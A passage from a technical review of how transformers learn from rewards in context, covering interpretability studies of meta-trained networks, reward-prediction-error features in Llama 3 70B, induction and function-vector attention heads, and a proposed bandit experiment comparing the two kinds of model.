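It is less clear why training produces such tags. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a transformer might store information that later tokens use. In pre-caching, training shapes a feature because it will be useful later, even if it does nothing for the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the feature helps the current prediction, and later tokens happen to benefit too. To separate the two, the paper trains "myopic" transformers, in which the computation at one position is not trained to help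 predictions at other positions. The amount by which an ordinary transformer outperforms a myopic one measures how much pre-caching it does.

Both explanations are plausible for the tree. During training the network predicts an action after every interaction, so a tag might help with the prediction at its own position as well as with later ones. A myopic network should fail to learn the tags if they require pre-caching, but no one appears to have trained one on these mazes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that without pre-caching, a transformer cannot learn even an induction head except by accident. An induction head is a circuit of at least two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

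### How far the findings extend

Transformers of the same design learned to compute an angle in grids and to tag junctions in trees. Neither method is a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Following the angle would lead an agent into any wall between it and the goal, and the tags are so useful because a tree has only one route to each state. Training on optimal actions apparently produces whichever method needs the least computation for the family of tasks, so a different family might produce a third method.

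The network was also given a fixed record of someone else's exploration and only had to exploit it. Once the record contains the reward, no uncertainty remains about the goal, so the study can't show how a network chooses where to look for a reward it hasn't found. An agent that gathers its own experience has to make that choice from the first step.

Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of their training runs. Runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different strategies. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) reports this for recurrent networks trained by RL². On a bandit where exploring to learn was only just worthwhile, some of 1,000 networks with different starting weights explored and learned, while the others never tried the uncertain arm. When learning was clearly worthwhile or clearly not, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. Three-layer transformers on grids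 and trees may be equally consistent, but analysing one run of each is not enough to tell.

Fang and Rajan repeated their analysis with six layers and with encodings in which neighbouring states were no more alike than distant ones, but they ran these controls mostly on tree mazes. The encoding control matters more for the grid, because if neighbouring squares have similar encodings, the input already contains part of the map and the network has less to work out from the recorded steps.

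### Transformers trained on learning histories

The only published study of the internals of transformers trained on learning histories appears to be by Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*. They trained six-layer transformers to imitate three algorithms from short transcripts. One was Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The tasks had five states and three actions, so the table held 15 values, and each transcript had at most 16 steps. The network was trained only to match the algorithm's actions and never received the table.

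After training, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to recover the table from the network's activations. On a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average, the decoder's error was 0.011, compared with 0.895 for an untrained network. Shuffling the feedback between transcripts raised the error to 1.06, so the decoder was picking up something the network had computed from its own transcript. Value is therefore almost perfectly decodable in this transformer, which was trained to imitate a value-based algorithm, while in Fang and Rajan's trees it is decodable only near the reward. The training target is a likely reason, because predicting a Q-learner's next action requires its current value estimates, including the wrong ones, while predicting the optimal action requires only the way to the goal. The tasks also differ greatly in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

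Wu and colleagues then checked whether the network updates the table as Q-learning does. They decoded the table before a step, applied the Q-learning rule to it, and compared the result with the table decoded after the step. The error was 0.017. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two accurately decoded tables will always differ by roughly the right update, however the network arrived at them. Even the decoder for the untrained network, which could barely recover the table, had an error of only 0.216 on this test.

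The network may not perform the updates one by one. Each Q-learning update depends on the table produced by the previous one, and Wu and colleagues' construction for running such an algorithm needs more layers as the number of steps grows. Six layers are too few for 16 sequential updates. But in a transcript this short, most updates change different table entries and don't affect one another, so the network could compute many of them in parallel.

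On transcripts twice as long as those in training, the gap between the network's action probabilities and the algorithm's grew by 0.051 for Q-learning but only 0.010 for UCB, on a scale where 1 means complete disagreement. This fits the idea that the network has difficulty with long chains of updates like Q-learning's, since UCB needs only totals for each arm, which attention can add up in any order. However, Wu and colleagues say that the result does not identify what the network does, and that their decoders cannot single out one internal algorithm. A stronger experiment would change the decoded table inside the network and check whether the network's actions changed to match.

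No study appears to have done this, or to have applied Fang and Rajan's methods to a transformer that learned Dark Room by algorithm distillation. A goal decoded from such a transformer would be evidence of learning from rewards only if it changed when the rewards changed, because a transformer can infer a goal from movements alone. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without goal labels. Linear decoders recovered the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network on.

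### Networks trained by RL²

RL² networks have received more attention, but most of the evidence about their internal state is indirect. Alver and Precup tested their belief-state account by comparing an RL² agent with a control agent. The control agent lost its memory after every episode, but from the second episode on, its input identified the current task. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the information that RL² carries between episodes must be a belief about the task. In a bandit where one of two arms always gave a reward, both agents chose at random once and then stayed with the rewarding arm, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten choices. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

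Each of these environments had only two tasks, and one reward was enough to tell them apart. The belief state was therefore one yes-or-no value, and an agent that repeated what had worked would look the same as one that tracked this belief. Alver and Precup did not try to decode the belief from the network's hidden state.

*Learning Not to Learn* examined the hidden state. In networks that learned, it settled at one of two fixed points, depending on which arm was better. Where learning had no benefit, it always settled at the same point. The two fixed points seem to represent a final decision about which arm is better, but they do not show how the network combined the rewards to reach it. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares ordinary RL² networks with networks that also learn to predict what they will observe next.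 The added training brings the internal state closer to the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian agent. Training for reward alone may therefore leave a network with a cruder summary of its history, as long as that summary is good enough to act on.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in transformers trained for reward, though their task put no rewards in the context. The agent had to identify which of four possibilities was true, using tools that gave noisy evidence and carried a penalty for each use. They trained one set of networks on the final result and another on a score for the immediate progress made by each query. Linear decoders recovered the correct probabilities of the four possibilities about equally well from both, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024.

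Wu and colleagues tested the networks on 1,024 situations in which the optimal strategy and a strategy that looks only one query ahead disagree. The networks trained on the final result agreed with the optimal strategy 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.4% for those trained on immediate progress. When the number of remaining queries rose from two to four and the evidence stayed the same, the action probabilities shifted by 0.187 in the networks trained on the final result and by 0.021 in those trained on immediate progress.

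## Do language models compute reward prediction errors?

In the tree mazes, a transformer trained on optimal actions reached the reward without learning the value of most states. Language models aren't trained this way, but an early study found signs of value learning inside one during trial-and-error learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 70B has internal features resembling temporal difference errors, and that switching them off makes its choices worse. The paper describes the model as trained only to predict the next token, which suggests that the study used the base version. Llama 3 70B is now far behind the leading models.

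### One error worked by hand

In each episode of the Two-Step Task, Llama makes two choices between left and right. On the first, left leads to a state called Apple and right to one called Orange, and neither earns points. The second choice earns a fixed number of points and ends the episode. Nothing is random, unlike in the two-step task that Wang and colleagues gave their 2016 network. Llama reads the history as short sentences about what it picked, which fruit it saw and how many points it got.

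Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with Q-learning, whose temporal difference error is

δ = R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. After each step, Q(s, a) moves by αδ. They set γ to 0.99 and α to 0.1.

Suppose a Q-learner assigns a value of 3 points to picking left at the start, 2 to picking left in Apple, and 5 to picking right in Apple. It picks left and arrives in Apple. It receives no points, but the error is 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95, because the discounted value of the best action in Apple is higher than the 3 points assigned to left at the start. That value rises by a tenth of the error, to 3.195. The learner then picks right and gets 9 points. There is no next state, so the error is 9 − 5 = 4, and the value of right in Apple rises to 5.4.

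A myopic learner (γ = 0) would have no prediction error on arriving in Apple. The first move always earns 0 points, so the learner's estimate for that move stays at 0 and it never has a reason to prefer left.

### How well Q-learning describes Llama's choices

Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes. Demircan and colleagues chose actions at random for the first seven episodes of each run, then sampled them from Llama's own probabilities. Because of the random start and a prompt that encouraged exploration, the experiment provides little evidence about whether Llama would have explored unaided. The 70B model earned significantly more than chance and often found the best pair of choices, while the 8B model stayed near chance.

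They then fitted three simple models to the 70B model's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic learner 2,864, and a rule that repeats past choices 5,745. Q-learning fit significantly better than the myopic learner (p = 0.001), which suggests that Llama's opening moves took later points into account. But Q-learning still fit the choices only loosely, giving them a typical probability of 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether the score includes the random episodes, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

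The repetition rule did worse than chance. A rule with adjustable strength could not have done so, because setting its strength to zero gives chance performance. The result therefore rules out rigid repetition but not a mild tendency to repeat, and Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

### Matching features to errors

Llama's residual stream represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers, most of which mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a combination of a few active features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The search for features that resemble reward prediction errors had four steps.

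1. Record the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 layers, or blocks, at the word "pick" just before each choice.
2. Train a separate autoencoder for each block. Its loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁², where h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of feature activations. The second term keeps most features at zero.
3. Calculate a Q-learner's errors over the course of the task.
4. Correlate every feature with those errors and keep the feature with the highest correlation.

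The autoencoders were trained on 18,000 vectors from the ordinary task and from two versions in which the points or the transitions changed halfway, since sudden changes produce large prediction errors. The feature that best matched the reward prediction error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, and its activation jumped when the points or transitions changed. Other features tracked the Q-values.

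A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the error share about a third of their variation. Picking the highest of many correlations exaggerates the match, but with thousands of data points, a few dozen active features in each of 80 blocks are too few to produce 0.58 by chance. A likelier problem is that other quantities are correlated with the error, such as the points just received or how surprising the latest words were. A feature for surprise would also jump when the rules changed. Demircan and colleagues compared their features with immediate rewards in this task, but not with surprise. They also averaged the Q-learner's error over the last four steps, partly because this matched Llama's activations well.

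Demircan and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on the same task, a single small game, so the features may be specific to that game. They acknowledge that these autoencoders cannot find such features in arbitrary tasks.

### Predicting a learner in a grid

In the second experiment, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a five-by-five grid. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama predicted each agent's next action from the record so far, rather than choosing actions itself. Its predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with rewards set at random to 1 or −1. The actions were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the rewards.

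But the effect was small. Removing the rewards lowered the probability that Llama assigned to the agent's action by at most about 0.07, and only later in the run. Swapping the rewards' signs lowered it even less. Swapped rewards still mark the goal, so a model can use them to identify it without treating them as good or bad. Llama probably learned most of what it needed from the actions, which is consistent with the weak effects of reward that Kwon and colleagues found on programming problems.

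A reviewer suggested that a simpler rule might explain Llama's behaviour, which is to repeat in each state the action taken there in the best episode so far. Demircan and colleagues tested this rule in the version of the paper published in 2025. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than the rule did in the Two-Step Task, but in the five-by-five grid the rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's. They then used a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting square in each episode, where the rule performed near chance but Llama still learned to predict the agent's actions.

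This rules out copying from a single episode, but not copying the agent's most recent action on the same square, whichever episode it came from. That rule would also work from a new starting point, and the paper reports no test of it on the grids.

Llama might also represent the values of an agent it reads about without using them to make its own choices. Algorithm distillation shows that a model that predicts a learner well can become a learner once its own actions enter the context, but Llama took no actions in the grid task.

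### What the interventions establish

To test whether the features affect Llama's behavior, Demircan and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set chosen features to zero. In the Two-Step Task, switching off the one feature in block 34 significantly lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Multiplying the feature by −10 weakened the correlations of later features with both values and errors. In the grid, switching off four features from block 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error, made Llama's predictions significantly worse. Switching off the features with the lowest correlations did little harm in either task.

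So the chosen features affect what Llama does, which the correlations could not show, but they may not work as errors. An error in Q-learning changes the estimate for the action that led to it, and so changes what the learner does the next time it is in that state. Removing a feature that worked this way could make choices worse, but so could removing one that held the latest reward or the value of the current state. The control features don't separate these possibilities, because a feature unrelated to the error may have little to do with the task. Fairer controls would be equally active features that track rewards or surprise.

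A stronger test would keep the text unchanged and increase the feature's activation only immediately after one outcome. If the feature acts as a reward prediction error, Llama should then be more likely to choose the action that led to that outcome the next time it is in the same state, and decreasing the activation should make that choice less likely. No one appears to have published such a test.

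### A similar signal without rewards

The third experiment had no rewards or actions. Demircan and colleagues arranged 15 everyday words into three groups of five, linked each word to four others, and gave Llama a random walk of 401 words along the links. Llama had to predict each next word. Because all four neighbours were equally likely to come next, the best possible accuracy was 25%, which Llama reached after about 100 steps.

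Temporal difference learning can apply here too. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits counting for less. Its error is

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 for every other, and s′ is now the next state. This is the ordinary error with a visit in place of a reward, calculated separately for each state. When a walk crosses from one group to another, the expected visits to the new group rise and those to the old one fall, so the error is large even if the step itself was unremarkable.

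Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (0.62) than with a table of next-word probabilities (0.49). The gap was larger for the errors, with correlations of 0.60 for the temporal difference error and only 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on those probabilities. Switching off the best-matching feature, in block 64, reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

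If this reading is right, the signal is part of a general way of predicting what comes later, and it concerns rewards only when the text does. It would also be less surprising that a model trained on text has such a signal. Demircan and colleagues suggest that predicting further ahead helps a model build a more general representation of its input. But they trained separate autoencoders for each task, and the features they switched off were in different blocks, so their experiments don't show that one feature serves all three tasks.

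Part of the graph result has a simpler explanation. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on random walks over a four-by-four grid of words. Some attention heads add information about the previous word to the current one. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so over many steps each word's average activation comes to blend information about the word and its neighbours. Applying one round of this blending to random vectors was enough to produce a map of the grid.

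The successor representation can be written as

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where T holds the probabilities of each next state and I stands for the current state itself. One round of blending gives I + T, which is close to the first two terms. Llama's activations could therefore resemble the successor representation more than they resemble T alone, without any learning from errors. This does not explain why features tracked the errors so much better than surprise.

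In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama 3.1 8B both copies and infers structure in such tasks. They mixed walks from two graphs and found that the model kept separate maps of both. Moving late activations from a run on one graph into a run on the other also carried over a preference for the first graph's links. However, the model had already seen many of those links in the first run, so the activations could have carried copied information.

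Neither of these studies looked for temporal difference errors, and Demircan and colleagues did not identify the circuit that produces them. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) later traced the learning of repeated sequences to attention heads that copy selectively, but those sequences contained no rewards.

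### Other models and newer work

For the 2025 version, Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results closely matched Llama's. In the Two-Step Task, both models performed worse than Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less well, yet their features correlated with the errors about as strongly. So a model can apparently have error-like features and still learn poorly. The paper reports no interventions on these two models and no search for the features in the 8B Llama, which would have been a useful comparison because it failed to learn. No independent group appears to have replicated the study.

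The closest work on newer models, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), studied a different kind of reward. The models solved mathematical problems, and the reward was 1 if the final answer was right. The value of a partial solution is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there, which Xu and colleagues estimated by generating several continuations. If one paragraph raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the reward prediction error is 0.5 with no discounting. Small networks could predict both values and errors from under 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations. Xu and colleagues call these numbers value neurons and dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond to reward.

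When Xu and colleagues used the predicted errors to choose among four candidate next steps, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons ranked a problem it would solve above one it would fail about 67% of the time, only modestly better than the 62% achieved using question length alone.

Xu and colleagues set to zero the 1% of activations in one layer that they had identified as value neurons. This cut one model's accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations made almost no difference. Recall of facts also hardly changed. But Xu and colleagues caution that the value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, and removing those could damage a model regardless of what they represent. Demircan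 and colleagues' controls don't rule out the same problem for the feature in block 34.

Most of these experiments used Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the signals may partly come from that training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a small Qwen model through similar training, using one autoencoder for all its checkpoints. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps, but the researchers did not search for values or prediction errors.

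The reward prediction errors in Xu and colleagues' work concern the model's own progress. The reward never appears in the context, so a model can have these dopamine neurons without learning anything from rewards it reads. A direct test would be to show a model a series of scored attempts and check whether the neurons respond more strongly to a score of 7 after several scores of 2 than after several scores of 9.

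## Do language models' in-context learning circuits match those of meta-trained reinforcement learners?

Only attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, so earlier attempts in the prompt can affect the next choice only through them. If language models and meta-trained reinforcement learners learn from rewards in the same way, their heads should move similar information to similar places. Researchers have traced several circuits of attention heads in language models, but they used prompts that contained examples with correct answers or repeated sequences, and no rewards.

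### Copying a token and summarising a task

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that previous token at the current position. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor", the position of "Okafor" carries a record that "Mrs" came just before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position of "Okafor" because of that record and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

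Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads drive in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared at the point in training when in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, because a model that is bad at ordinary prediction can improve more with context.

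Plain induction isn't enough for learning from rewards. On a square the agent has visited before, an induction head would copy the agent's last move there, whether or not that move led to a reward. This would fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that flipping or removing rewards hardly changes how much a language model improves, but nobody has shown that induction heads are the reason.

Other heads carry a summary of the task, known as a function vector. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "up, down", their output encodes something like "give the opposite", and adding it to a run without examples makes the model do the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for such heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's ten examples. They then replaced one head's output with its average ā over intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

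score = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, a := ā) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

In 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads reduced accuracy on new examples more than removing induction heads did. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the larger models depended more on induction heads, so part of the disagreement was about what counts as in-context learning. Many function vector heads began training as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads.

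A decision-pretrained transformer has to infer which task it faces, and a function vector in a language model is a plausible counterpart to the result of that inference. No one appears to have tested whether a list of choices and rewards produces a function vector that represents "the second arm is best".

### Copying that depends on what came before

Induction also becomes ambiguous when a token has had several successors. Saanum and colleagues built sequences from chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a", where each letter stands for a random token. After c, the next token is a in one chunk and b in the other, so a model must consider what came before c. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict such sequences. Some induction heads in their later layers learned to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to any successor.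 Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely impaired the largest model's. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The selective heads seem to rely on heads that gather the preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed one such head from the layer just before a selective induction head. The induction head still attended to successors of the current token, but almost never to those from the right kind of chunk. The researchers reproduced their results in four other models.

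A circuit like this could distinguish two visits to the same square under different goals if earlier text marked the goal. It would not favour rewarded moves, because these heads match on what came before a move, and the reward comes after it.

### From labelled examples to an answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a longer path. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. Compliments might get "foo" and complaints "bar". The last sentence has no label, and Qwen3-4B, a base model, supplies it in five steps.

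1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. The label token then holds both the class and the label's own identity.
2. Sixteen heads in early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. Later heads pool this into one signal at the final arrow, which works as a gate. Without the signal, the heads in step 4 attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
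3. Two heads write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow.
4. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, compare this class with the classes stored at the label tokens and copy the labels that match.
5. The last layers turn the copied labels into output probabilities. About two dozen heads, the brakes, push down whichever label came most recently.

The evidence comes mainly from pairs of prompts that differ in one place. Gao and Gao moved selected activations from one prompt into the other and measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When the prompts differed in their labels, 86% of the effect ran through the label tokens' attention values. When they differed in the class of one example sentence, most of the effect (2.35 out of 2.87) ran through the label tokens' keys. Swapping in a different sentence of the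 same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

Removing heads gave consistent results. With twelve examples, the margin was 0.68, which makes the right label about twice as likely as the wrong one. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, and removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39. Removing the same numbers of random heads changed it by 0.02 and 0.22. The largest effect of removing a single head was 0.14. When Gao and Gao kept only 79 heads active at the final arrow, the margin was about 60% of the intact model's, and with 189 heads it was larger than the intact model's. That test did not disable any heads at the label tokens, so it covers how the model reads the stored information but not how it writes it.

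Two other base models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, use the same kinds of parts, though in different heads. The gate is the least certain part, because removing the repeat detectors changed the gate signal in all three models but changed the answers as expected only in Qwen.

The model does this task by lookup, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembles gradient descent. The same parts might also handle rewards. In a line such as "picked foo, reward 1", the reward token could play the role of the label token and store the name of the arm before it. The attention heads that read these tokens would then have to attend to high rewards and copy the arms stored there. If they gave every reward of 1 the same attention, they would favour the arm with the most rewards in total rather than the one with the highest average. Nobody has looked for such a circuit.

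### Putting induction heads into algorithm distillation

Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, added induction heads to meta-trained models by hand. In their transformers, each token combines the last action, its reward and the current state. The attention pattern of these n-gram heads is fixed rather than learned. Each head looks at the last n tokens, or just the last n states, finds earlier places where the same sequence appeared, and attends to the token that came next. When the agent returns to a square, the head retrieves the move the agent made there, the reward it received and the square it reached. The rest of the network still has to learn how to use that record.

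Zisman and colleagues trained models on only 100 goals in Key-to-Door. The models with n-gram heads performed nearly optimally on new goals, while ordinary algorithm distillation levelled off well below that. Zisman and colleagues' largest dataset had 750 histories of 200 episodes each, or 7.5 million steps. Laskin and colleagues had generated 204.8 million steps, 27 times as many, for a similar result. But Laskin and colleagues were not trying to find the smallest dataset that would work, so the comparison on the same 100 goals is better evidence for the benefit of n-gram heads than the factor of 27.

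N-gram heads also made training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories, Zisman and colleagues found a near-optimal model after trying about 20 random combinations of settings with the heads, but needed more than 400 without them. With 10 training goals, neither model generalised. In a three-dimensional version of Dark Room, they shuffled the attention pattern so that the head retrieved the wrong records. The model then scored 0.51, compared with 0.52 without an n-gram head and about 0.7 with a working one, so the benefit came from retrieving the right records and not from the extra weights.

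### Why a useful part may not form by itself

Ordinary training may not readily produce these heads, even though they help so much, because it makes small changes that each lower the loss. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, and neither is much use alone. Predicting the most common action is a simpler rule and lowers the loss sooner. Zisman and colleagues cite evidence that transformers learn such rules first, and that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade as the network comes to rely on its weights. Learning histories may also make copying less useful at first, because the agent starts out acting almost at random, so its last move on a square barely helps predict its next one there.

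A network can also learn another method, as Fang and Rajan's transformers did with their maps and tags, so the benefit of inserting n-gram heads doesn't show that ordinary algorithm distillation models contain them. Even a model with heads that show the copying pattern may not rely on them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this reliance by removing the heads with the highest copying scores in each layer and, separately, the same number of randomly chosen heads.

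Gao and Gao's gate is an example of a part that forms only under the right conditions. They trained small transformers from random weights on an artificial version of their task, with new labels in every prompt. This is meta-training without the reward. The six networks stored information at the label tokens and read it back with one or two heads in the last layer, but none had a gate. Reading the examples was always correct in their training data, so a signal for when to read them had no use. Gao and Gao then changed the data so that labels that never repeated did not predict the answer. Four of five networks learned this version, and all four developed a gate.

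Most natural text contains no labelled examples, which would explain why language models have a mechanism for detecting whether the context is useful. A network trained by algorithm distillation nearly always has useful information in its context, so it may not need such a mechanism.

### The two kinds of model side by side

In this table, "intervention" means that researchers changed the input or the activations and observed the effect. "Correlation" means that they only found a quantity in the activations. The entries for meta-trained networks come mostly from Fang and Rajan's grid and tree tasks, and the entries for language models come mostly from tasks with labelled examples.

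| | Meta-trained networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What context tokens store | Map position and angle to the goal, or a tag for the route: correlation | The class of the preceding sentence, alongside the label: intervention |
| What the model reads when it decides | Tokens near the agent and the goal, or tokens for the current junction: intervention | Labels whose stored class matches the new sentence: intervention |
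| How reward enters | In the same token as the state and action; false rewards change choices: intervention | As separate text; attention in many heads varies with it: correlation |
| Path from reward to choice | Unknown | Unknown |
| New symbols | Works with new state vectors: intervention | Works with arbitrary labels and random tokens: intervention |

In both columns, context tokens store the results of earlier computation, and later attention picks out the relevant ones. This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because some of it follows from the architecture. Information stored in a token can reach other tokens only through that token's keys and values. Gao and Gao make a related distinction between the parts any transformer would need for their task and those that depend on training. What the tokens store is more informative, and it differs between the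 two kinds of model. A sentence's class depends only on the sentence, whereas a tag in a tree maze depends on a chain of recorded steps leading to the reward. No one has found a language model circuit that spreads information outward from a reward like this.

The rows on reward are the least complete. When Fang and Rajan removed the reward from the context, the network's map of the grid hardly changed, but its representations of the tree changed more. In the grid, the network seems to build its map from the movements and use the reward to locate the goal on it. In language models, nobody has traced a path from a reward to the next choice, either through the score-sensitive heads that Song and colleagues found or through Llama's features that resemble temporal difference errors.

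Both kinds of model can handle new symbols, but the existing meanings of words also influence language models. When Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", only about half of Qwen3-4B's margin followed the examples, and the rest followed the words' meanings. Swapping the two labels made these effects nearly cancel, and the margin fell from 5.40 to 0.35. Similarly, in the bandit tasks, language models kept choosing a poor arm called "Highest Reward". Fang and Rajan's state vectors were random, so they had no prior meaning that could interfere.

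### When a circuit finding carries over to another model

Even two copies of the same network can learn different attention heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models up to 50 times from different random weights. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in one of the earliest layers but 0.70 in a middle one. It fell further as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small, made the heads more consistent across copies, and the residual stream varied less than the heads did.

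Records of trial and error run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the heads that write into Gao and Gao's label tokens are in the middle layers. A search for matching individual heads could therefore fail even between two copies of one model, let alone between a three-layer network and a language model. However, Gao and Gao found the five strongest reader heads at the same layer and head numbers in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, though they could not explain why.

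Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- They do the same thing.
- They emerge at a similar point in training.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They interact with other parts in the same way.
- They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, with nine training runs per size. These heads emerged after about two billion tokens in nearly every run, but their position in the model varied much more than their timing.

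Comparisons between meta-trained networks and language models are useful when they match parts by what they do and how they interact. A part's depth and when it forms during training mean little when one network has three layers and the other 36, and they train on entirely different data. Yin and Steinhardt's results show that size also matters, so researchers should test several sizes of both kinds of network before concluding that a difference comes from pretraining.

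### A fair test

No published study has run the same interventions on both kinds of model in a task with rewards. The methods for this comparison already exist, and a two-armed bandit task would be enough.

1. Train small transformers to predict the best arm from written records of choices and rewards, starting from several sets of random weights. Use the language model's own tokens, so that both kinds of model have to connect a reward with the arm named before it. Train a second set with one token per choice, to see how much that connection matters. Use base versions of the language models.

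2. Give both kinds of model the same records, with new names for the arms each time. Choose records on which simple rules disagree. Wu and colleagues searched for such histories systematically and fixed the set before examining their networks. Suppose foo earned 1 and 0, and bar then earned 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Foo has the higher average. Bar is the last choice, the last rewarded choice, the most frequent choice and the arm with more reward in total.

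3. Change a single reward. If foo's 1 becomes a 0, a model that goes by averages should switch from foo to bar. One that repeats the last, most frequent or most rewarded choice should pick bar both times. UCB1 would pick foo both times, because it has tried foo less.

4. Move activations between the two versions at the changed reward token, a few layers at a time and with keys and values separate. Moving both at every layer reproduces the full change in any transformer, even an untrained one, as Gao and Gao prove, so it reveals nothing. Compare the results with those for random heads from the same layers.

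5. Express each effect as a share of the model's total response to the changed reward, because the two kinds of model may respond with very different strength. Count a step as shared if the same intervention works in the same direction in both, with an effect clearly larger than that of the random heads.

If the third step shows that changing the reward hardly affects a language model's choice, the fourth step has no path from reward to choice to trace. Experimenters could then use longer records or tell the model to choose the arm with the highest average, as long as they change the meta-trained network's prompts in the same way.

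The models should first answer without written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons before it acts, in a text version of a grid with a key and a door. They could decode whether it held the key from its activations before it reasoned, with 100% accuracy on unseen states. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them little control over its moves, but swapping in reasoning text from another decision redirected those moves. In a model like this, reward may affect choice partly through the words the model writes, so experimenters would have to swap those words as well as the activations.

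## Can further training make a language model a reinforcement learner in context?

Nearly all the language models people use have been post-trained, often with reinforcement learning. This training may partly explain the leading models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Post-training designed for the purpose could go further and turn a language model into a meta-trained reinforcement learner.

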